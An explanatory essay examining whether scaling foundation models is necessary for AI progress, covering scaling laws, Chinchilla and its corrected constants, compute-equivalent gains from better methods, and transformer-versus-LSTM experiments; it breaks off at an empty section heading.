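# Is scaling foundation models necessary for AI progress? The evidence from 2020 to 2023 and since

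## What the question asks

Scaling, in artificial intelligence (AI), means giving a model more parameters, training data or training computation while the method stays the same. For a decade, most gains in AI capabilities came from larger training runs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Researchers disagree about whether progress requires spending on this scale. Some expect much of it to come from better training methods, better data or small systems built for a single task, in which case progress would not depend on the few organisations that can pay for the largest runs. Part of the disagreement arises because people use the word "necessary" to make quite different claims.

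### Basic terms

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that developers train on broad data, generally using self-supervision at scale, and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. In self-supervision, the training task comes from the data itself instead of hand-made labels. For example, the model may have to guess a hidden word in a sentence. Developers can adapt the trained model by fine-tuning it, which is a shorter round of training on examples of the task, or by giving it a written instruction. The paper's examples were the language models BERT, from Google, and GPT-3, from OpenAI, as well as OpenAI's CLIP, which matches images with text.

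A foundation model is a neural network, essentially a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next one. Training compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The average error is called the loss. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) tre​ats scale as three quantities: the number of parameters (N), the number of tokens in the training data (D) and the training compute (C). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from one or more of these three quantities.

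For language models, C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the training compute in operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To process each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six.

GPT-3 makes a convenient example. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained it with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens:

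6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" lists the training compute for GPT-3 as 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), calculated from the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters rather than the rounded 175 billion. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about ten years to do this. The smallest model in the same family, with 125 million parameters, was trained on the same number of tokens and took 2.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/1,400 as much.

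Brown and colleagues left the attention operation out of the formula, which typically makes up less than a tenth of the total compute for the models they examined. Some designs use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, and only that fraction counts. Researchers also count N differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embeddings, the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, whereas the later Chinchilla study from DeepMind included them. The formula also implies that a developer can double a model's parameters without using more compute by halving the number of tokens.

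Compute-equivalent gain provides a common unit for comparing a better method with a bigger training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to calculate it. Researchers train a model with compute C and measure its performance before and after adding the improvement. They then estimate C′, the compute that the unimproved method would need to reach the second score. The gain is C′/C, so if the old method would need five times the compute, the gain is 5.

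One of their cases is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on benchmarks (standard tests) of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times more training compute, so the gain on those tests exceeds 20. That gain may not extend to other tasks. Davidson and colleagues warn that such improvements are often specific to a domain, while the benefits of more training compute tend to be general. The gaps between tasks are widest in their survey for InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human examples and preferences. Its gain was above 3,900 at following instructions, but it had none on many other language benchmarks.

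The gain from a new method can also depend on how much compute one starts with. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. These were tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters, but the result means that any single figure for a new method's advantage is incomplete without the scale at which it was measured.

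### What developers can scale

Scaling usually means increasing parameters, training data or training compute. The compute a model uses when answering and the compute its developer uses for experiments before the final training run have also become important. An increase in one of these can make up for a decrease in another. Ré and Arora's *Foundation Models are Entering their Data-Centric Era* describes an open model that could beat OpenAI's closed model on standard benchmarks with 30 times fewer parameters. The method put each question to the small model through many different prompts and combined the answers statistically, which took more computation per question.

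Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements have come increasingly from post-training (further training after the main run) and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than from model size alone. Whether OpenAI scaled up for GPT-5, released in August 2025, depends on whether one counts only the model's training compute or all the compute behind it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it performed better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. New post-training techniques let OpenAI cut the main run roughly tenfold for the same performance. But OpenAI's projected spending on all research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute behind GPT-5 was probably higher.

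The gap between the two counts is large. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, and 22.6% and 12.3% at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These estimates have wide error margins. They also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the shares of operations may differ.

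### Four claims about necessity

Scaling is sufficient for AI progress if it produces progress by itself, and necessary if progress cannot happen without it. Much of the literature on scaling concerns sufficiency. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) distinguishes a weak hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law when compute grows. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. The paper argues that the weak version is testable but uninteresting without a link to abilities, and that the strong version is untestable until its proponents predict which abilities will appear and when. Scaling could be unnecessary even if either hypothesis is true, because other methods might produce the same progress.

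Progress may also depend on better methods and more compute together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two simple models of progress. In one, capability is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by training compute (C = A × T, where C now stands for capability), so a better algorithm can replace missing compute at any scale. In the other, which is deliberately extreme, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them, and further improvements add nothing until compute grows. If the second model is close to the truth, a field's advances could come from new methods and still require scale.

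"Scaling is necessary for AI progress" can then mean at least four things:

1. *The any-advance claim*: no advance happens without larger models.
2. *The catch-up claim*: developers can reproduce a capability that some model already has only at the scale of the original.
3. *The frontier claim*: the frontier of general capability rises only with scale. The frontier is the best performance that any model has reached at a given date, and general capability is competence across many different tasks, including tasks the system was not built or trained for.
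4. *The discovery claim*: only those who train or experiment at large scale discover new methods.

Toolformer refutes the any-advance claim, because it used a new technique to make a small model outperform a much larger one on several tests. It doesn't refute the frontier claim, since it wasn't the most capable model overall. It also doesn't show that AI can progress without foundation models, because Toolformer is itself a small foundation model.

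To refute the catch-up claim, a later model has to match an earlier one with less compute. This seems to happen routinely. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year, although Gundlach and colleagues found far slower progress at small scales than such averages suggest. Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, complicates the matter. It can work with as few as 1,000 examples, and the small model gains the capability with little compute, but only because someone had already trained the teacher. Whether that counts as a refutation depends on whether the teacher's compute is included in the total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly advance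 the frontier, since it needs an existing teacher.

The frontier claim is the one most people care about, and it is much harder to refute. Refuting it would take a model that beats all others across a broad range of tasks even though its developer scaled nothing up. GPT-5 comes close to meeting that test if we count only its final training run, but not if we also count experiments. Defenders of the claim should therefore say in advance which quantity has to rise. If growth in any of the five quantities is enough to uphold the claim, no result could count against it, because the industry's budgets grow every year.

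Records of past models are relevant to the frontier claim but can't settle it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the performance of leading models to scaling. That share rose from 77% to 88% over time, while the training compute of the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold. These data cover only the approaches developers took, so they can't show whether an untried approach would have worked.

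The definition of generality can also settle the frontier claim in advance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) makes large scale part of what "general-purpose AI" means, so no small system could qualify, however versatile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires only that a system perform a variety of tasks, so AlphaFold 3 qualifies, although it predicts the structures of biological molecules and many readers would call it specialised. A fair test has to define general capability by what a system can do, regardless of its size.

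The relevant measure for the discovery claim is the compute used in the research. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in the main training stage of two prominent open model families, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute that the original papers reported. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, would still have allowed about half of them. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and training GPT-3 took nearly 8,000 times as much.

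So the discovery claim is false as a universal statement about the past, but it may be getting closer to the truth. Among innovations that needed more than negligible computation, the computation used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and unpublished work at closed laboratories. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation in total, but some of those could not have been made on a laptop because they needed a great many chips at once for a short test.

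### Narrow advances and large models

Three advances from 2020 to 2023 come up often in this debate. Contrastive image-text models learn to tell which caption belongs to which image. Some can then classify images zero-shot, meaning without training examples for that task. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Someone could call each a narrow-task advance, meaning one first shown on a single kind of task, whatever its later uses, and then argue that none of the three depended on large general models.

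That last step is open to challenge. GPT-3, the model that made in-context learning famous, is a standard example of a foundation model. Brown and colleagues gave it ten times as many parameters as any earlier non-sparse language model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) and tested it on more than two dozen datasets, from translation to arithmetic. Bommasani and colleagues list CLIP, a contrastive model, alongside it, and Ré and Arora also call the diffusion generators DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion foundation models. To the extent that the first contrastive and diffusion systems were also large for their date, they combined a new method with scale, and we cannot tell from their success alone which of the two was responsible.

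GPT-2 had already shown some in-context learning with 1.5 billion parameters, though its results were far weaker. An idea may first appear in a small system and become useful only in a large one. That history would count against the discovery claim and in favour of the frontier claim.

### Which evidence tests which claim

No single kind of evidence covers all four claims.

| Kind of evidence | What it can test | Where it falls short |
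|---|---|---|
| Theory and scaling laws | Whether more scale lowers the loss of a given method; this bears on sufficiency | Cannot exclude a better method |
| Experiments at equal compute | The any-advance and catch-up claims | Mostly small models, and gains can change with scale |
| History of the three advances | The any-advance and discovery claims | Method and scale often rose together |
| Small specialised systems | The any-advance claim, and the catch-up claim on one task | Little bearing on general capability |
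| Statistical studies of released models | The catch-up claim, and the frontier claim as a description of the past | Cannot observe routes that nobody took |
| Surveys and forecasts | What researchers expect, mainly about the frontier claim | Opinion, which later results can overturn |

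## What scaling laws imply, and what they leave open

The theoretical case for scale starts from the finding that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as the model and its training run grow, so researchers can predict the result of a large run from small ones. Kaplan and colleagues measured this with models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. When data were plentiful, the loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. When the model was large and data were the limit, it was proportional to D^−0.095, where D is the amount of data. When they divided compute, C, optimally between model size and data, it was proportional to C^−0.050.

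These exponents are small. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5% (2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95), and using ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. But the trends held over many orders of magnitude, and little else about the model seemed to matter. Changing the ratio of a transformer's width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should use most of any increase in compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a model should have about 5.5 times as many parameters but train on only 1.8 times as many tokens. They favored size even though doubling the data lowers the loss more than doubling the parameters does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model learns more from each token, so it needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Developers largely followed the advice, and trained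 most of the biggest models of the next two years on roughly 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

### The Chinchilla law

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and found that, contrary to Kaplan and colleagues' results, parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan by which training adjustments get smaller over time) for all their runs, whatever the length, which made training on less data look worse than it was. Many of their models were also very small. Hoffmann and colleagues tested both recommendations at a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, and the model of the size they recommended, 2.8 billion parameters, beat the one of the size Kaplan and colleagues' results recommended,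 4.74 billion.

They summarised their runs in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss and E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The second term is the loss added by a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

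The team then tested the formula on a large model. DeepMind already had Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. For the same budget, the analysis recommended a model about a quarter of the size with far more data, so they trained one and called it Chinchilla. Putting both into the formula gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
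| Training compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Parameter penalty (406.4/N^0.34) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data penalty (410.7/D^0.28) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss (E plus both penalties) | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.03, and its additional training data lowers it by 0.09. Chinchilla also used slightly more compute, but that doesn't explain the improvement. With 1.2 trillion tokens, it would have matched Gopher's compute, and its predicted loss would still round to 1.94. Even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a predicted loss only 0.05 lower than Gopher's, because that is all the loss the formula attributes to Gopher's limited size.

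Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, as predicted. It scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, and averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4% on 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench. This is strong evidence against the need for ever more parameters, but not against the need for compute, since Chinchilla used as much compute as Gopher and more than four times as much data.

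The test was also imperfect because Chinchilla had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a more precise stored copy of its parameters and a slightly different mix of data. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared the old and new training setups on a model with 680 million parameters, the new one clearly did better. Better methods therefore probably account for some of the gap, but with only two comparable runs at this scale, we can't say how much.

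The constants themselves turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart, using the position and colour of each dot, and fitted the formula again. They found two errors. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors where it should have added them up. The original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The new fit agrees with 20:

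L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these constants, the predicted losses are 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The smaller model's loss is still lower, but by about 0.03 instead of 0.06. The higher floor matters more in the long run. Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 above the floor in the original fit and is 0.16 above it in the new one, so correcting the curve-fitting cut the estimated improvement available from further scaling by about a third.

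### The Bitter Lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Neither law says that developers should rely on scale. That conclusion comes from two broader arguments.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the first in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin summarise it, he reviews seventy years of AI research in areas such as chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers did well for a while by building human knowledge into their programs, but general methods of search and learning later overtook them by using more compute. Because computing power also keeps getting cheaper, he concludes that researchers should work on general methods that can use it.

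Sutton's argument supports a weaker conclusion than people often draw from it. He compares two kinds of algorithm, and people had to invent the kind that won. He also grants that specialised methods can win in the short term, which refutes the claim that any advance requires scaling. And if progress comes from cheaper computing, a developer could benefit by waiting for prices to fall, without spending more.

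Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add a case that comes closer to showing that scaling is necessary. The basic algorithms of deep learning existed in the 1980s but became effective only in the 2010s, when researchers had large datasets and graphics processors. This shows that compute was necessary for deep learning, but we don't know whether it would have been necessary for every alternative.

The second argument is the scaling hypothesis, which the independent writer Gwern Branwen set out in a 2020 essay and defended two years later in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. It holds that simple neural networks will gain more and more general abilities as developers scale them up. Its first premise is that loss will keep falling predictably. In 2022, Branwen wrote that "the curves have not bent".

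The second premise connects loss to ability. A model can't memorise text it has never seen, so to predict such text well it must find compact regularities. On this view, the most compact account of a text is a model of the world that produced it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this the compression hypothesis and trace it to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. The hypothesis is weakest in its use of "compact". Researchers infer that the simplest predictor contains a model of the physical world, but learning theory doesn't prove this. Its results about simple models use a technical measure of simplicity.

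Branwen also suggests that differences between network designs disappear at scale, so developers may as well use the simplest. If so, better designs would be no substitute for compute. His later notes count against this. He writes that networks without attention, the operation that lets a transformer relate distant words, were surprisingly competitive in research but remained "distinctly inferior". He also writes that nobody expected diffusion models, which appeared in 2020 and soon dominated image generation. Extrapolating existing scaling curves would not have produced them.

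The hypothesis doesn't require ever more parameters, though. After reading the Chinchilla paper, Branwen predicted that parameter counts in dense transformers would stop growing, but that scaling would continue in other ways.

### How much does compute buy?

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same curves much less favourably. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. Each generation used roughly 70 times as much compute as the last, so some improvement was to be expected. Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. Because loss falls as C^−0.050, where C is training compute, the compute needed rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 therefore takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed every year, but Ord argues that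 they leave the exponent unchanged.

His measure exaggerates the problem. Loss can't go below the floor, so accuracy in this sense has a maximum, and progress near that maximum looks hopeless for any method. A better measure is the excess loss, the distance between the loss and the floor. Lu (2026) explains in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that if parameters and tokens grow together, the excess loss is proportional to C^−κ, where κ = αβ/(α + β). The corrected Chinchilla constants give κ ≈ 0.18, so halving the excess loss takes about 50 times the compute, or about 90 times with the original constants. These are large increases, but on this measure a GPT generation still brings a substantial improvement.

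A small drop in loss can also be very valuable. Chinchilla's predicted loss was only 1% to 3% below Gopher's, depending on the constants, yet it scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. Ord accepts a version of this reply, noting that the value of better AI may rise faster than its cost, and that companies had much room to increase spending when they discovered the laws.

The paradox does not by itself make scaling less necessary. If every known method has poor returns, the frontier will advance only when someone pays for a huge increase in scale. Ord's more relevant point is that such inefficiency suggests there are better approaches to find. The human mind reaches general intelligence without reading the whole internet. A defender of scale could reply that evolution did much of the training in advance. Even so, the example shows that a more efficient learner can exist, though not how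 to build one.

Loss may also be the wrong thing to measure. Kaplan and colleagues found that improvements carried over to other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, but they left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks. In Chinchilla's case it mostly did. The model beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Its unprompted text was about as toxic as Gopher's, averaging 0.087 on an automatic toxicity scale compared with Gopher's 0.081.

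Branwen offers a plausible reason why loss and ability don't always improve together. Knowing facts helps a model predict far more tokens than reasoning correctly does, so training rewards memorising facts first. If that's right, the last small reductions in loss could bring the most interesting abilities, which would strengthen the case for scaling. But we couldn't predict from the loss curve alone when those abilities would arrive. Some researchers argue that certain abilities appear only above a particular model size, which is a separate dispute about in-context learning and how to measure it.

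### What happens when data run short

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their scaling laws couldn't all hold forever. If training data grow as slowly relative to compute as they recommended, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that the two laws cross at around 10¹² parameters and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and speculated that transformers might reach their best possible performance there.

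The crossing point is less than three times GPT-3's compute. GPT-4 used over 20 times as much compute as the crossing point, if the figure in the Forethought essay is right, and was still a perceptible leap over GPT-3. The limit came from one way of dividing the compute budget between parameters and data. Under the Chinchilla law, data grow as fast as parameters and the contradiction disappears.

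Larger models instead need enormous amounts of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 216 trillion, about 150 times the number used to train Chinchilla. The formula also assumes that almost none of these tokens are repeated during training.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a law for developers who have to reuse their data. They separate D, now the number of different examples, from T, the number of examples the model sees in training, counting repeats:

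L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, so the loss always lies between E and L₀. The first two terms in h are the familiar penalties for too few parameters and too little training. The third grows with the number of parameters and penalises overfitting, which means memorising the training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. A fixed set of data therefore has a best model size, and a larger model does worse however long it trains. With 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was about 250,000 parameters.

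Bryant and Liu also checked how well each formula could predict the runs that used the most compute from those that used less. The Chinchilla formula was typically off by about 2% on the Chinchilla data, but by about 17% on small transformers trained repeatedly on the same collection of simple stories. The new formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 comparisons. One of the two exceptions was on those same stories, so the new formula doesn't fully solve prediction for repeated data either.

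These results weaken the claim that scaling is sufficient, since adding parameters alone can make a model worse. They don't show how soon data will limit the largest developers. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work suggesting that a model needs fewer tokens per parameter when its data is better. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues suggest in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that developers may get around a data shortage by training models on data the models generate while acting in simulations or the real world. Better data could therefore substitute for more data, though producing it may take a lot of compute.

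### From "more compute helps" to "nothing else would do"

A scaling law supports one claim about necessity. If a developer keeps the same method and already divides its compute in the best way, it can reach a lower loss only by using more compute. To conclude that AI progress needs more compute, we also have to assume that no other method would do better with the same amount. The laws can't support this assumption because they contain no variable for the method. Bryant and Liu state that each fit holds only for one family of network designs, one kind of data and one training recipe. The constants change if any of these changes.

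Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the model's shape hardly matters doesn't fill the gap, because it came from varying the proportions of a transformer. The kind of network clearly did matter, since the older LSTM design they tried matched the transformer on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

The exponents could change as well. Hoffmann and colleagues note that, for the usual kind of training, the data exponent could in theory be as high as 0.5, far above their fitted 0.28, and they encourage research into methods that raise it. If both exponents reached 0.5, halving the excess loss would take 16 times the compute instead of 50 or 90. This is hypothetical, and the corresponding figure for parameters comes from theory about networks with only two layers, but it is consistent with the scaling law. Chinchilla had already lowered the loss on a fixed compute budget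 just by dividing it differently between parameters and data, which is equivalent to a measurable gain in compute.

Lu argues the opposite, that the scaling laws make repeated efficiency gains necessary. Lu distinguishes the operations required to train a model from the energy and time needed to perform them. If a developer has the same energy supply every year and efficiency doesn't improve, Lu's exponent of 0.063 implies that the excess loss falls by only 14% in ten years. If efficiency doubles every two years, the excess loss falls by 25%. Lu concludes that without such doublings, scaling would become too expensive to continue.

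The size of the effect depends heavily on the exponent. With the corrected Chinchilla value of 0.18, the same two scenarios give reductions of 35% and 55%. Lu also allows that developers can rely partly on larger budgets. The argument therefore shows that developers need better hardware, algorithms and systems if they want to keep scaling at an acceptable cost, but it leaves open whether they need to keep scaling.

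Counting better algorithms as extra compute can obscure that question. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three. Multiplying these gives growth in "effective compute" of about tenfold a year, with algorithms the largest factor. The measure is useful for forecasting, but it can't help decide whether scale is necessary, because even a new algorithm that needed no extra hardware would count as a rise in effective compute.

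Scaling laws have been somewhat reliable when the method stays fixed. The largest budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget experiments was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and they correctly predicted which of two models would perform better at nearly 200 times that amount. They also saw the curve bend slightly at the top of their range, which could mean that the best models for very large budgets are even smaller than they predicted. So scaling laws can show that more compute is sufficient for a lower loss within the range that researchers have tested, and probably some way beyond it, but they can't show that more compute is necessary, because that depends on how other methods would perform with the same compute.

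## Experiments that change the training method at equal compute

Researchers can find out how other methods would perform with the same compute by changing only one part of the training method. They then measure the compute-equivalent gain of the change.

Gundlach and colleagues treat this gain as a function of scale. If the old method needs compute C to reach a certain loss and the new one needs C/f(C), the gain at that scale is f(C). When the loss curves of the two methods have the same exponent, f is constant, so a change that halves the compute needed for a small run also halves it for a large one. When the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with scale. An experiment at a single scale can't distinguish the two cases.

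### Small improvements to the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues started with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer built from current components and replaced one component at a time with an alternative. They measured the compute each version needed to reduce its loss to 5.3, the lowest level all of them could reach.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (keeping the network's internal numbers in a stable range) before each layer's operations | Normalisation after them | 1.87× |
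| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimiser | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding, from the original transformer | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation (a non-linear step inside each layer) | GeLU activation | 1.17× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05× |

The changes saved less compute together than multiplying their separate gains would suggest. For four of the improvements made to transformers since 2017, multiplying gives 3.55×, but a model without any of them needed only 1.33 times as much compute. Going from an LSTM to the modern transformer gave a measured gain of 7.9×, while multiplying gives 21.7×. The paper compares swapping an older part into a modern model to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping one part at a time can therefore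 exaggerate what each part contributes. The size of the exaggeration is uncertain because the combined figures come from fitted curves, and individual training runs give 2.7× and 5.9× instead of 1.33× and 7.9×.

### The gap between LSTMs and transformers

The team then trained whole families of models on the same web text: transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. Assuming a loss floor of 1.9, they fitted a curve to each family:

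Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

The transformer's advantage widens from 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 to 29× at a loss of 4.4. According to these formulas, the advantage is proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so it grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. A transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089 instead of 0.093, so the later refinements hardly changed it.

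Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of the budget of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they calculate, the old method would need about 3,360 times as much compute as the new one. The total has three factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers of the proportions Kaplan and colleagues recommended | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
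| From those proportions to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |

Because the factors multiply, each change's share is calculated from logarithms. The first two changes account for about 88% of the total, and both give larger gains at larger scales. Most of the remaining 2.6× comes from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The paper takes the 2× gain for these models from other studies.

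Gundlach and colleagues calculated the Chinchilla factor instead of measuring it. They assumed the original Chinchilla formula was correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following the earlier advice. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, the same calculation gives about 2.4×.

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, the total gain from better algorithms may be only about 20×, less than the 32× that a decade of Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip density every two years, would bring. A developer with a small budget could adopt all these methods and still get only a small fraction of a large developer's benefit.

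This makes it hard to treat method and scale as rival explanations of progress. The transformer and a 2023-sized budget would each have achieved far less without the other, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Even the measured speed of progress depends on which older design is the baseline. If developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the design, the models' advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers is assumed to stay at 2×.

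Better methods can still achieve a lot at a fixed scale. An earlier version of the paper projected a gain of 21,400× by 2025. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates that the gain would have been 155× if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and nearly all of that comes from one invention, the transformer.

### Doubts about the extrapolation

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the projection to 2023 spans about five orders of magnitude of compute. Anson Ho raises this objection in an Epoch AI newsletter post. He led an earlier study of published models that estimated the 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. Ho finds the evidence for scale-dependent gains persuasive but not conclusive, partly because the slopes might change at larger scales.

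The total is very sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied that difference by 25% in each direction, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The statistical error in each exponent is much smaller than this, at most 0.001, but imperfect tuning could easily cause a larger error. The version of the paper they presented at ICML 2026 gave a total of 6,930× for the same period, about twice the current figure. The share from scale-dependent changes is steadier, at close to 90% in that version and 91% in a projection to 2025 budgets summarised by their laboratory, MIT FutureTech.

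That share may be too low. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute, reaching 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. The two estimates are inconsistent, but either would put mixture-of-experts models in the scale-dependent group.

Another possible weakness is that all the LSTMs in the main comparison had a single layer. Two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size the team tried, and their loss fell more slowly with compute, but nobody knows whether one layer would remain the best choice in a model thousands of times larger. The team also left out more recent LSTM designs. However, all the models read passages of only 128 tokens, which probably favoured the LSTMs, because Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens.

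Extrapolating the fitted curves only to the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a partial check. At those levels, the curves put the transformer's advantage at about 77×. Ho's earlier study had estimated 60×, and another had estimated 20× to 50× at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The estimates agree reasonably well, but they can't confirm a projection to compute levels a thousand times higher.

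The experiments also cover only pretraining, the main training run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was equivalent to using ten times more pretraining compute. Forethought suspects that the reinforcement learning behind these models also works better at scale, because a model has to succeed occasionally before training can reward its successes, but it found no conclusive evidence.

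### Better data at equal compute

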